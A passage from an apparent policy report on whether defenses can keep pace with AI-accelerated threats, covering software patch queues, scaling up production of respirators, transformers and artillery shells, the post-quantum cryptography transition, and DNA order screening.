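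Attackers now act within days of an announcement. The security company Rapid7 found that in the third quarter of 2026 they exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). About 71 percent of exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Given Moody's median of 87 days, a flaw that attackers choose to use is typically exposed for about twelve weeks. Writing the patch sooner doesn't shorten this period if the flaw is announced with the patch, because attackers then start sooner too. It helps mainly when attackers might find the flaw by themselves.

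### Lohn and Jackson's model

Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), modeled the race between exploiting and patching software flaws before AI agents could do much of either. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022) compares the time attackers need to write an exploit with the time developers need to write a patch and the pace at which users install it, then varies each to see what automation would change. Lohn and Jackson find that automatic exploit writing helps attackers more than automatic patch writing helps defenders, but that faster installation could matter more than either. They also find that better discovery of flaws could favor attackers.

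A simpler calculation shows why installation matters so much. Suppose a flaw becomes known on day 0, a patch appears on day 14 and an exploit appears on day 30. After the patch appears, half of the still-unpatched systems install it every 87 days. The table gives the average time a system is vulnerable to the exploit.

| Case | Average exposure |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 110 days |
| The patch is ready at once | 99 days |
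| The exploit is ready at once | 140 days |
| Users install twice as fast | 49 days |

An instant patch saves only 11 days because most of the exposure comes after the patch exists. An instant exploit adds 30 days because systems are then open to attack from the start. The calculation assumes that neglected systems get the patch at the same steady rate as the others. Many never get it, which makes installation even more important.

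Since 2022, exploit writing has sped up much as the model assumed, and attackers have already gained most of what they could from it. If the patch comes out on day 0 and the exploit on day 3, the average exposure is 123 days, and an instant exploit would add only three more. Installing patches twice as fast would cut the average exposure to 60 days. The conclusion about discovery is harder to judge, because Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview before the public. Such a head start can reverse an attacker's advantage if defenders finish their repairs before similar models spread.

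### Evidence in the defenders' favor

Most of the flaws that AI finds have not led to attacks. VulnCheck has traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. Across all software, the catalogue held 93,450 new entries for 2026 by November 9. The French technology site Clubic reported that the total passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice as many as in all of 2025, while the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent.

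If the total number of flaws doubles and the share that is exploited stays constant, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from roughly 700 to 1,400. A constant share also means that attackers have so far kept pace with discovery rather than falling behind. Defenders can ignore most of the queue if they know which 1.4 percent of flaws will be exploited, but it is difficult to identify those flaws within the three days that attackers need.

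The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026. CyberScoop reported in November that the agency found these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Rapid7 detected AI in only 8 percent of the incidents it tracked, although attackers' use of AI is easy to miss. Good practice includes installing updates promptly, which organizations find hard, but it also includes measures that don't depend on patches. For example, requiring a second proof of identity at login can stop an intruder who has stolen a password, even if the software still has flaws.

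The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued in 2026 that AI favors cyber defense. One reason to think so comes from his earlier argument that hackers face a trade-off between speed, the intensity of the damage and control over its effects, so improving one usually means giving up some of the others. Using AI to find a way in faster does not by itself remove that trade-off. The argument is stronger for sabotage by governments than for ransomware, where criminals can try thousands of victims and profit from the few attacks that work.

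AI can also reduce the number of new flaws. Developers who use it to scan their code before release keep flaws out of the public queue, and some could use it to rewrite old programs in languages that rule out whole classes of flaw. In the invented example, suppose arrivals fall from 1,000 to 100 a month after the first year. The maintainers' 300 repairs a month would then clear the backlog of 8,400 in three and a half years. If AI also raised their repairs to 1,000 a month, they would clear it in just over nine months. Preventing flaws is the most hopeful long-run prospect for defenders, because attackers gain nothing from a flaw that never reaches users.

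### The bottleneck in late 2026

Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and review does limit how fast it reports findings. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but maintainers had received only 1,862 that had gone through this review. Some of the rest were duplicates, and others had yet to be reported. Even so, between May and November, reports reached maintainers more than six times as fast as patches came out. For volunteer open-source projects, repair, including the checks maintainers have to make first, therefore has the lowest throughput, and faster review would mostly lengthen the maintainers' queue.

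For companies such as Microsoft, which can pay people to repair their own products, the longest delay comes afterwards, while customers test and install the updates. Open-source flaws face the same delay once a patch exists. OpenSSF therefore wants governments to pay for maintenance and testing as well as audits, and to hold vendors and operators responsible for getting repairs into the systems they run. Paying only for more audits would speed up the discovery of flaws, which is already fast.

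Because fixes face a deadline, it matters whether the delay comes from a long queue or a slow step. Moody's cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that freely downloadable models trail the best ones in cyber capability by four to seven months. If maintainers take up a serious flaw immediately, the fix reaches half of users in about 101 days, which is within that lag. A fix for a flaw at the back of a four-year queue would come too late, even if the repair itself took only two weeks.

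## Making, building and installing protective equipment

Once a software repair exists, anyone can copy it for nothing. Someone has to make each respirator, air cleaner, transformer or artillery shell separately, so the people who need them wait first for production to start and then for it to reach them. The time until everyone is covered is

T = L + N/r

where L is the lead time, N is the number of units needed, and r is the number produced per month. Suppose (the numbers are illustrative) a government orders 60 million respirators of an existing type. The first one arrives after six months, and the plants then make 5 million a month. Full coverage takes 6 + 60/5 = 18 months.

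| Change | Months to full coverage |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Design becomes free and instant | 18 |
| Lead time falls by half | 15 |
| Older plants make another 1 million a month from the first day | 15 |
| Output doubles | 12 |
| People need only half as many | 12 |

Free design saves nothing here because the respirator already exists. For a new product, design would be part of L.

Doubling output saves six months only if the larger plant takes no longer to build. If it takes four months longer, it still finishes the order in month 16, two months before the smaller plant would. But it delivers no respirators before month ten, by which time the smaller plant would have delivered 20 million. In a pandemic the smaller plant could easily be the better choice.

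### What fills the lead time

A manufacturer that wants to expand has to order machines, put up or refit a building, hire and train staff, and prove that the product meets its standard. Each of these tasks includes some analysis. The division below is a judgment, since nobody has measured it for protective equipment.

| Part of the lead time | Analysis that AI could shorten | What still takes time |
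|---|---|---|
| Ordering machines | Writing specifications, finding substitutes for scarce parts | The machine builder's backlog and production |
| Building | Plant layout, engineering drawings, permit applications | Construction, wiring, the power connection |
| Hiring | Screening applicants, preparing training material | Practice on the machines |
| Qualifying the product | Planning tests, tracing the causes of defects | Trial runs, physical tests, the regulator's decision |

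If analysis took two of the six months and AI eliminated all of it, full coverage would take 16 months instead of 18. Even that saving assumes that all of the analysis is on the critical path, but a company can write its training material while it waits for machines.

Money also shortens lead times, within limits. In April 2020 the Department of Defense paid several companies to expand respirator production, and expected one of them, Honeywell, to complete a federal order in 10 months instead of 13.

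### Respirators in 2020

N95 respirators are disposable masks that filter out at least 95 percent of airborne particles. American factories made about 20 million a month in 2019 and 150 million a month by the end of 2020, according to *One Year Later* (Stubblefield, 2021), a briefing by an analyst at the US International Trade Commission. The commission's own study, *COVID-19 Related Goods*, puts the 2019 figure at about 30 million a month. Monthly output therefore grew to between five and seven and a half times its 2019 level in roughly a year.

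The machines that assemble respirators were already highly automated, but manufacturers lacked meltblown fabric, a web of very fine, electrically charged plastic fibers that does most of the filtering. A new meltblown line cost less than $10 million, which is cheap for industrial equipment, but the lines are hard to run and produce slowly. Lydall, a US supplier, started the pandemic with one line. It expected a second by the end of 2020 and a third in May 2021, CBS News reported.

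New manufacturers also faced a long and costly approval process. Up to 20 won approval, but they didn't start production until the autumn of 2020. Until then, hospitals made their existing supplies last longer. Health officials relaxed the single-use rule for respirators, and by August 68 percent of nurses reported wearing the same kind of mask for five days or more. In the formula, reuse lowered N when nobody could raise r fast enough, but it also somewhat reduced safety.

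Fear of a later slump in demand also held back investment. Dan Reese, president of the mask maker Prestige Ameritech, told CBS News that he had spent his savings on expansion during the H1N1 flu outbreak and ended up nearly bankrupt. Demand did fall in 2021, hospitals stayed with familiar brands, and many of the new manufacturers couldn't find customers.

The government can reduce that risk under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows it to promise purchases and pay for new capacity. The law also lets agencies move their orders ahead of other customers', which changes who is supplied first but does not itself increase production. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, reports that suppliers had delivered nearly all of the 166.5 million respirators on such priority contracts by September 2020.

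### Large power transformers

Large power transformers connect power stations and high-voltage lines to the rest of the grid. Storms and physical attacks can destroy them, and a region may need replacements before its hospitals and water pumps can run normally. The available figures include buyers' waiting times but not factory output.

| Date | Wait for a large power transformer |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 5 to 12 months from US manufacturers |
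| 2021 | About 50 weeks |
| 2024 | About 120 weeks |
| Spring 2025 | About 128 weeks |
| May 2026 | Up to four years for high-capacity units |

The 2010 figure comes from a Department of Energy study cited in Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet*. The next two come from *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024) by NIAC, a federal advisory council, and the last two from EEPower's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows* and pv magazine (2026). These sources cover slightly different types of transformer, so the exact rise is uncertain, but the wait has clearly more than doubled since 2021.

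Waits can grow even if factories have not slowed down, because the buyer also waits for every order already in the queue. If Q units are ahead, the formula becomes T = L + (Q + N)/r. Between 2019 and 2025, US demand rose 116 percent for substation transformers and 274 percent for those that connect power stations to the grid. With demand rising that fast, manufacturers could have expanded a great deal and still fallen further behind.

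Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* explains that transformer manufacturing is expanding slowly because few companies can afford a factory. Manufacturers also complain of shortages of raw materials and skilled technical workers, according to MarketScale's *Grid OEMs are racing to build in the US*. Siemens Energy's new plant in North Carolina should start production in early 2027.

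AI might help more with transformers than with respirators. Pereira (2026), in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, reports that manufacturers build only about 1.3 large units per design, so engineers need a new design for almost every order. Software that designed transformers quickly would free those engineers. Software that helped utilities agree on a few standard designs could do more, because factories could build ahead of orders and neighboring utilities could lend each other spares. Moving a 400-ton transformer would be just as hard with either kind of software.

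POWER Magazine reports that some people in the industry see no real shortage of transformers and blame the way utilities buy them. Early orders placed to secure a production slot could lengthen the queue, but poor purchasing is unlikely to explain the whole increase in wait times when demand has more than doubled. The average wait for the smaller distribution transformers that serve neighborhoods fell from over 100 weeks in 2023 to 30 in spring 2025, which gives some reason for optimism.

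### Artillery shells since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States was making about 14,000 shells a month for its standard 155 mm howitzers. The Army planned to reach 100,000 a month by October 2025. The Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (July 2026) reports that production in March 2026 was 36,000 a month.

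In 2024 the Army announced that it was making 155mm shells at a rate of 40,000 a month, and *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo, 2025) noted that it gave the same figure a year later. In June 2025 the Army still expected to miss its production goal by only a few months, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). Output had hardly grown for almost two years.

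One plant forges a shell's steel body, and another fills it with explosive. Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026) quotes the audit as calling production of these metal parts "the limiting factor" for reaching 100,000 shells. Figures for each plant come from Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

| Metal parts plant | Monthly goal | Monthly output, March 2026 |
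|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |

These outputs total 46,000, which is 10,000 more than the number of finished shells. The difference may come from timing or how the Army counts, but filling and packing could also have delayed some shells. The Army was behind on that step too. It expects new plants to raise filling capacity to 140,000 a month by December 2027, which would leave metal parts as the clear bottleneck. Explosives and propellants may also limit production. In May 2024 an Army official called the time needed to start producing them a challenge (Roaten, *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*).

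The Mesquite plant cost the Army $469 million. Its operator, General Dynamics, won the contract in November 2022 and opened the plant in May 2024, but by March 2026 it had not made one part that met the specification. According to the audit quoted in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026), the company had proposed adapting machines built for an older shell, and the Army agreed because those machines were available and new ones would take longer to get. The decision saved lead time on ordering machines but added far more on qualifying the product.

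The Army now wants 20,000 parts a month from Mesquite and another 9,000 from other suppliers by December 2028. If the other three plants meet their goals, that would be enough for 100,000 shells a month, more than three years late. The auditors note that the Army has not explained how Mesquite will reach its target.

Gifts to Ukraine, foreign sales and training have taken more than 3.6 million shells from US stocks since the war began. Replacing them would take 100 months at 36,000 a month and 36 months at 100,000, even if no more shells left the stocks. A faster design process would not have helped, because the Army already had the shell it wanted. Better engineering analysis might have helped if it had shown in 2022 that the adapted machines were unsuitable, and AI could plausibly do such analysis. But the Army already knew that choosing those machines was risky, and chose them to save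 time.

### Comparing the three cases

| | N95 respirators | Large power transformers | 155 mm shells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20–30 million a month | 50-week wait | 14,000 a month |
| Peak or latest figure | 150 million a month | Wait of 128 weeks to four years | 36,000–40,000 a month |
| Time elapsed | About 1 year | About 5 years | About 4 years |
| Main constraint | Filter fabric, approval of new manufacturers | Factory capacity, materials, skilled labor | Forged metal parts |

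Respirators probably scaled up fastest because the machines were small and cheap and many companies could buy them at once. Shells need heavy forging equipment that only a few plants have, so a single failure removed 30 percent of the planned output. In both cases a component was in short supply, so a planner who counted only assembly lines would have greatly overestimated output.

Robots and AI-run factories might eventually shorten these times. Sean Lavelle argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that research on robotics and 3D printing could reduce the time between a concept and a weapon in the field, and the respirator makers did multiply their output quickly with highly automated machines. But the Army had also advertised Mesquite's "high levels of automation", and the plant produced nothing usable in its first 22 months. Unsuitable machines seem to have been the cause, so the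 case is weak evidence against automation in general, but it does show that an automated line still has to be installed, adjusted and tested. Writing in early 2025, Lavelle found general-purpose robots too clumsy for many tasks in making military hardware. They have probably improved since, but to shorten the lead time much they would have to build factories and machine tools as well as operate them. The robots also have to be made in a factory, which has its own lead time and monthly output.

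### RAND's study of physical defenses

The research organization RAND roughly estimated how much equipment the United States would need to get through a severe pandemic before a vaccine arrived. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) considers three hypothetical outbreaks and the material defenses against each.

| Outbreak | Defenses considered | Main recommendation |
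|---|---|---|
| Fast: spreads rapidly through the air | Respirators, air cleaning | Stockpile enough for all vital workers and their workplaces |
| Silent: infects much of the population before symptoms appear | Genetic sequencing to detect unknown pathogens | Also test wastewater from ten airports and nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers |
| Saturating: multiplies and persists in the environment | Filtered shelters, fully enclosed suits | Build and test prototypes |

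The study combines a nearly worst-case pathogen with a nearly best-case response, in which everyone obeys the rules and nobody stays home out of fear. It leaves open whether such pathogens are biologically possible. It uses them as a safety margin, so that equipment that works in these outbreaks will also work in milder ones.

In the fast outbreak, the aim is to protect about 16 million vital workers, who keep power, water, food and similar services running. Infections double every 3.43 days even under strict lockdown. Starting from one infected person, half of these workers have caught the disease after

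3.43 × log₂(8,000,000) = 79 days

The study assumes that a vaccine will be available for the whole population 130 days after the first death, which is the 100 Days Mission's target plus a month for production. Even on that ambitious schedule, the vaccine would arrive about seven weeks too late. By the same formula, an attacker who infected 1,000 of the workers at the start would reduce the 79 days to 44.

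Respirators and air cleaners would have to fill the gap. Together they must cut exposure by a factor of 100,000, by the study's estimate. A good reusable respirator lets through one particle in 200. If both the infected person and the worker nearby wear one, with filters that clean the air going out as well as in, exposure falls by a factor of 200 × 200 = 40,000. Air cleaning equivalent to replacing the room's air 2.5 times an hour provides the remaining factor of 2.5. Equipping all vital workplaces this way takes 16 million respirators and about 10 million portable air cleaners.

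| Time allowed to prepare | Respirators | Air cleaners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $800 million | $1 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Three to five years | $400 million | $500 million | $0.9 billion |

The one-year plan costs twice as much because US factories probably can't make that many units in a year without rapid and expensive expansion. Neither total includes storage or replacement. For the five-to-ten-year term, the study suggests that the government maintain reserve manufacturing capacity with steady orders. It also suggests automating vital services so that fewer people have to come to work, which would lower N.

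This programme would have to start before the outbreak. Making 16 million respirators in 79 days would require about 6 million a month from the first day, with no lead time. With the six-month lead time in the earlier example, the first respirator would arrive more than three months after half the workers were infected.

Good design can reduce the number of units needed. A disposable N95 generally lasts one eight-hour shift, so 16 million people working every day for 130 days would use 2.1 billion. Making these would take almost 14 months at the peak US production rate of 2020. With reusable respirators, each worker needs only one facepiece and spare filters. Patel and colleagues also propose machines that would turn stored N95s into reusable respirators. AI could help design such a machine, and a successful one would save far more time than a slightly better mask.

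Equipment protects people only once it has been fitted or installed. Respirators leak unless they fit, and the study recommends buying enough testing equipment to check all 16 million workers within a week. If each test took 20 minutes (an assumed figure), this would take about 95,000 testers working eight hours a day. The study suggests apps to help workers choose a mask that is likely to fit, and AI might make these good enough to replace some of the tests. Someone would still have to deliver and switch on 10 million air cleaners. With 10,000 people each installing ten a day, this would take 100 days, three weeks longer than the time available in the outbreak. Employers could do it faster by setting up their own, provided the instructions were clear enough for untrained staff. The study therefore recommends trials in which untrained workers work out how many devices a room needs.

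### Equipment that outlives the threat

Equipment with a long lead time may also arrive after the threat has changed. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, make this argument in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They write that defense planners have relied on a country's defenses developing as fast as science gives its adversaries new options. They expect AI to make those options appear faster, so that the development of defenses falls behind.

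Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and the Navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take ten years. By contrast, AI greatly sped up progress in predicting protein structures. The accuracy of computer predictions for the most complex proteins rose only from about 14 to 32 percent between 1994 and 2016. An analyst in 2015 who extrapolated from past progress would have predicted the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold soon achieved only for the 2070s, and would have been wrong by half a century.

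The comparison is somewhat unequal because it sets building a submarine against getting a result on a computer. A predicted protein or material still has to go through a laboratory and a factory before it threatens anyone. In November 2025 the authors knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority. But a submarine has to survive whatever adversaries build over its whole service life, so even a threat that takes twenty years to develop can matter.

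Generous and colleagues doubt that modifying existing systems will always be enough, and would rather prepare a wide variety of weapons that don't share the same weaknesses. They acknowledge that this could start an arms race. Civilian protection offers an easier way to cope with uncertainty, since some equipment works against threats nobody can describe in advance. A vaccine usually protects against one pathogen or a few related ones, while a respirator filters airborne particles of any kind. A respirator bought today should still work against a virus designed in 2030 if its owner replaces the filters every two to five years.

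## Laws, standards and organisations as slow steps

A factory that can make respirators still needs someone to approve them and a buyer authorised to sign the contract. Most such steps exist to prevent a particular harm, so a government that shortens one has to prevent that harm some other way or accept it.

| Step | What it does | Risk if people rush it |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | Lets outsiders find errors in a draft | The errors become binding |
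| Technical standard | Makes products from different companies work together | Products don't connect, or all of them share one flaw |
| Certification | Checks that a product does what its maker claims | Faulty products carry an official seal |
| Procurement rules | Limit corruption and make sellers compete | Officials overpay or favor their friends |
| Legislation | Binds everyone, after those affected have had a say | People evade the rule, or the next government repeals it |

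In 2020, Britain bought protective equipment without the tendering that procurement rules normally require. Suppliers recommended by ministers, members of Parliament or officials went into a separate queue. The National Audit Office found that about one in ten of them won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the others. The recommended suppliers may have been better, but the auditors found gaps in the paperwork that could have shown whether they were.

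AI can shorten some of the work of making laws and standards without weakening it. For example, it can sort ten thousand public comments in an hour. But a comment period lasts for months mainly because engineers need time to try out the draft, and that time shrinks only if they have good AI tools too.

### Replacing cryptography

Most secure connections on the internet depend on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line (key establishment) and proves who issued a message or a piece of software (digital signatures). The usual methods, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for post-quantum replacements, meaning ones that such a computer could not break. It published the first three standards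 in August 2024. The two main ones, ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes NIST's plan to retire the old methods. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). People may still use deprecated methods but accept a risk. NIST will disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). The replacement takes 19 years from the first call to that date.

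| Step | Dates | Months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | December 2016–November 2017 | 11 | 5% |
| Public attack | November 2017–July 2022 | 55 | 24% |
| Writing the standards | July 2022–August 2024 | 25 | 11% |
| Coding, certification and replacement | August 2024–December 2035 | 137 | 60% |

The last row is a plan, and many organizations will finish earlier or later. The first row leaves out decades of earlier mathematics, much as Moderna's two days left out years of work on coronaviruses. With these dates, instant design would make the whole process only 1.05 times faster. If AI also completed the public attack and the standards instantly, the process would be 1.67 times faster. Halving only the time in the last row would make it 1.43 times faster.

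During the public attack, cryptographers try to break the candidates. Nobody knows how to prove that a public-key method is secure, so confidence comes from skilled people trying to break it and failing. The candidate SIKE entered the contest in 2017 and survived nearly five years of these attempts. In 2022, two researchers broke it completely in about an hour on an ordinary computer. A two-year contest would have ended before they found the weakness.

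NIST took public comments on the draft standards for 90 days in 2023. The comments led it to add a safeguard to ML-KEM that stops people from using a key made for one security level at another. Those three months were about 1 percent of the 19 years, so skipping the comment period would have saved little time and lost the safeguard.

Programmers then have to turn the standard into working code, and they can introduce mistakes that aren't in the mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) mentions that Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, all of them in how programmers had implemented the algorithms. Certification exists to catch such errors. US agencies may buy cryptographic products only if an independent laboratory has tested them and a government program has then reviewed them. AI could help a lot with both the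 coding and the tests, but it could also flood the reviewers with new products, as it has flooded software maintainers with reports.

Replacement is slow partly because systems depend on one another. Moody and colleagues distinguish network protocols, software libraries, cryptographic hardware, the infrastructure that issues digital certificates, and applications. A bank's website can't use a certificate with a post-quantum signature until a certificate authority issues one and customers' browsers accept it.

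The switch to post-quantum cryptography has gone quickly where a few companies control both ends of a connection. Google turned on a draft version of post-quantum key establishment in its desktop Chrome browser in April 2024, four months before the standard was final. By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the web, used post-quantum key establishment, but post-quantum signatures were still almost absent from public websites. These figures are a year old and cover only web traffic, so they show little about bank cards, factory controls or military radios.

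Chrome's early start led to a compatibility problem that a standard normally prevents. The final version of ML-KEM was incompatible with the draft, so Google had to replace the draft version later in 2024. Chrome needed only an automatic update, but an electricity meter with the draft version fixed in its chip would have stayed incompatible for the rest of its life.

### HAWK and the findings of late 2026

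Two events in 2026 allow a comparison between a weakness in unused cryptography and one in widely used cryptography.

In 2022 NIST asked for additional signature methods. One candidate was HAWK, whose designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos Preview, guided by a researcher who was not an expert in lattices, then took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. Restoring the intended security would require doubling the key size, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

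Anthropic published the attack on HAWK on July 28, and PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew the scheme the next day. They had weeks to decide, because Anthropic had told them about the attack privately in June. The withdrawal was quick because no product used HAWK and other post-quantum signatures were available.

On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries that affect "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies named no algorithm and saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but they asked industry to upgrade quickly. These discoveries are harder to judge because they are secret. They are also easy to confuse with separate results on lattices that Anthropic published on November 30. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026),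 outside cryptographers found the lattice results interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards.

Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) knew of no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to move fast. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, backed the government's call, and quotes an outside cryptographer who described such a warning from the NSA as "quite rare".

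| | HAWK | Cryptography in use |
|---|---|---|
| Who relied on it | Nobody | An unknown but probably large number of systems |
| What the public knows | The full result | Neither the algorithms nor the weaknesses |
| Response | The designers withdrew it | The US government urged a faster switch |
| Time to remove it | One day after publication | Years |

The timescale of years comes from an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, before the December warning. Agencies must protect their most sensitive civilian systems with post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and with post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. They have until 2035 for everything else, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the order moved the final deadline from 2035 to 2030, but the other accounts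 give 2030 only for key establishment in the most sensitive systems. Google has set itself a target of 2029.

The two cases differ in more than deployment. The secret findings may be less serious than the attack on HAWK, and replacing something takes longer than giving it up. But the gap between one day and at least three years is far too large for these differences to explain. If NIST had hurried HAWK into a standard in 2024, device owners would now be removing it.

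### Could AI take over the public attack?

The HAWK case also suggests that AI could shorten the kind of review that found its weakness. A model with the same ability in 2023 might have found the weakness in the first week and saved the experts two years. Designers can now run such a model on their own work before they submit it, which would leave fewer weak candidates for others to study.

It is hard to know when an AI review has done enough. Anthropic writes that a year earlier, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers, so a review by the best model of mid-2025 would have cleared HAWK. If a month of machine time replaces five years of human attempts, a clean result shows only that this year's model found nothing, and next year's model may be much better. Somebody broke SIKE by using mathematics from outside the usual field, and a thousand copies of one AI model may all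 overlook the same idea.

People also have to check what the AI finds. In a separate project, Mythos Preview took a week to improve the best attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. The HAWK result was much easier to check because anyone could run it and see whether it worked. When a result can't be tested that way, a computer can sometimes check the proof, so checking could become fast for results that people can state formally.

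All this makes crypto-agility, the ability to replace a cryptographic algorithm quickly, more valuable. If each new generation of models can overturn the conclusions of the last review, more review before a standard is published won't remove the need to change it later.

### What a faster switch would cost

The NSA wants operators to list where they use public-key cryptography, renew the systems that issue their certificates, and deal with the equipment they can't update. AI is well suited to making the list, because it can search millions of lines of code for old algorithms, and it can also draft the replacements. It can do much less about a chip inside a satellite or a pump controller. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that owners may never be able to secure some of the equipment they buy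 today.

Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them later, once they have a way to break the encryption. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the resulting problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that information has to stay secret, y the years until the switch is complete, and z the years until an attack becomes possible. Secrets are at risk if

x + y > z

If messages must stay secret for ten years and a system switches at the end of 2030, x + y is about 14 years, and the old encryption would have to hold until the end of 2040. Switching two years sooner reduces the sum to 12 years but does not protect messages already recorded. Signatures are usually less urgent, because forging one achieves nothing once everybody has stopped trusting the old signature scheme, which may be why the order allows an extra year for them.

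Nobody outside the government and the companies can estimate z for the secret findings. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) puts Chinese and freely downloadable models about eight months behind the best American ones. If a rival model rediscovered the findings after that delay, attackers could have them in August 2027, more than three years before the first federal deadline. This is closer to a bad case than a forecast, because the findings may take longer to reproduce or have little practical use.

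Soghoian warns that rushing the coming switch could take important systems down. He compares the switch to the Y2K repairs, but without the years of planning and testing. A hospital outage does harm even when no attacker causes it. NIST asks for "both urgency and care", and Richard Horne, who heads Britain's NCSC, recommends a measured approach for most users.

Engineers can make a quick transition safer. A hybrid connection uses an old and a new method together, so an attacker has to break both. If an early version of the new method turns out to be weak, users are no worse off than before. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change.

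According to Soghoian, the experts who know the findings have had to promise not to disclose them. This secrecy keeps attackers from learning the details, but a hospital also can't tell which of its systems to change first. It removes a safeguard as well, because outside cryptographers can't check whether the warning is right, as HAWK's designers could when they had the full attack to examine.

### Screening orders for DNA

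Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order by comparing the requested sequence with a list of dangerous organisms and toxins and by checking who the customer is. Members of an industry consortium have done so voluntarily since 2009. A law requiring all such companies to screen has taken far longer to produce than the screening software.

The United States has had official guidance since 2010, but companies have been free to ignore it. In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework that would have made federally funded researchers buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025, days after its main requirements were due to take effect, Executive Order 14292 gave the office 90 days to revise or replace it. In August 2026, a year after that deadline, Fist and colleagues were still asking for the new framework. They also urged Congress to amend a biotechnology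 bill to require all providers to screen both orders and customers.

The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. A proposal like this becomes law only after the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text, and companies then get time to comply.

Better software would mostly help screening catch new threats, and would do less about companies that screen poorly. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts only 63 agents and toxins on the main US list and about 150 items once export controls are included. It argues that such lists will miss harmful sequences that AI designs from scratch, and recommends AI tools that judge a sequence by what it does. But it also finds screening uneven across the industry. A better program at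 a careful company has no effect on a careless one, and anyone refused by the first can go to the second, so the weakest provider largely determines how much protection screening gives.

Screening DNA orders costs money and sometimes delays an honest customer, so a company that does it voluntarily risks losing business to one that doesn't. A law can solve this problem, which software can't, by putting the same burden on every company. Somebody also has to decide which sequences count as dangerous. If the definition is too broad, vaccine researchers wait for weeks while staff review harmless orders, and if it is too narrow, dangerous orders get through. Lawmakers consult to learn how broad it should be. AI could speed up the review of flagged orders and so reduce the burden of a broad definition, which might make agreement easier.

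The American delay, however, doesn't look like careful consultation. The science office already had a finished framework from 2024 when it missed a 90-day deadline to improve it. Missing the deadline did nothing to catch errors, and it has left researchers and companies without a settled rule to prepare for.

### Buying software that AI has rewritten

If procurement delays AI-rewritten software, as the Institute for Progress expects, a lot of code could be affected. Fist and colleagues describe a project to translate hundreds of millions of lines of open-source code before 2030 into Rust, a programming language that rules out whole classes of security flaw.

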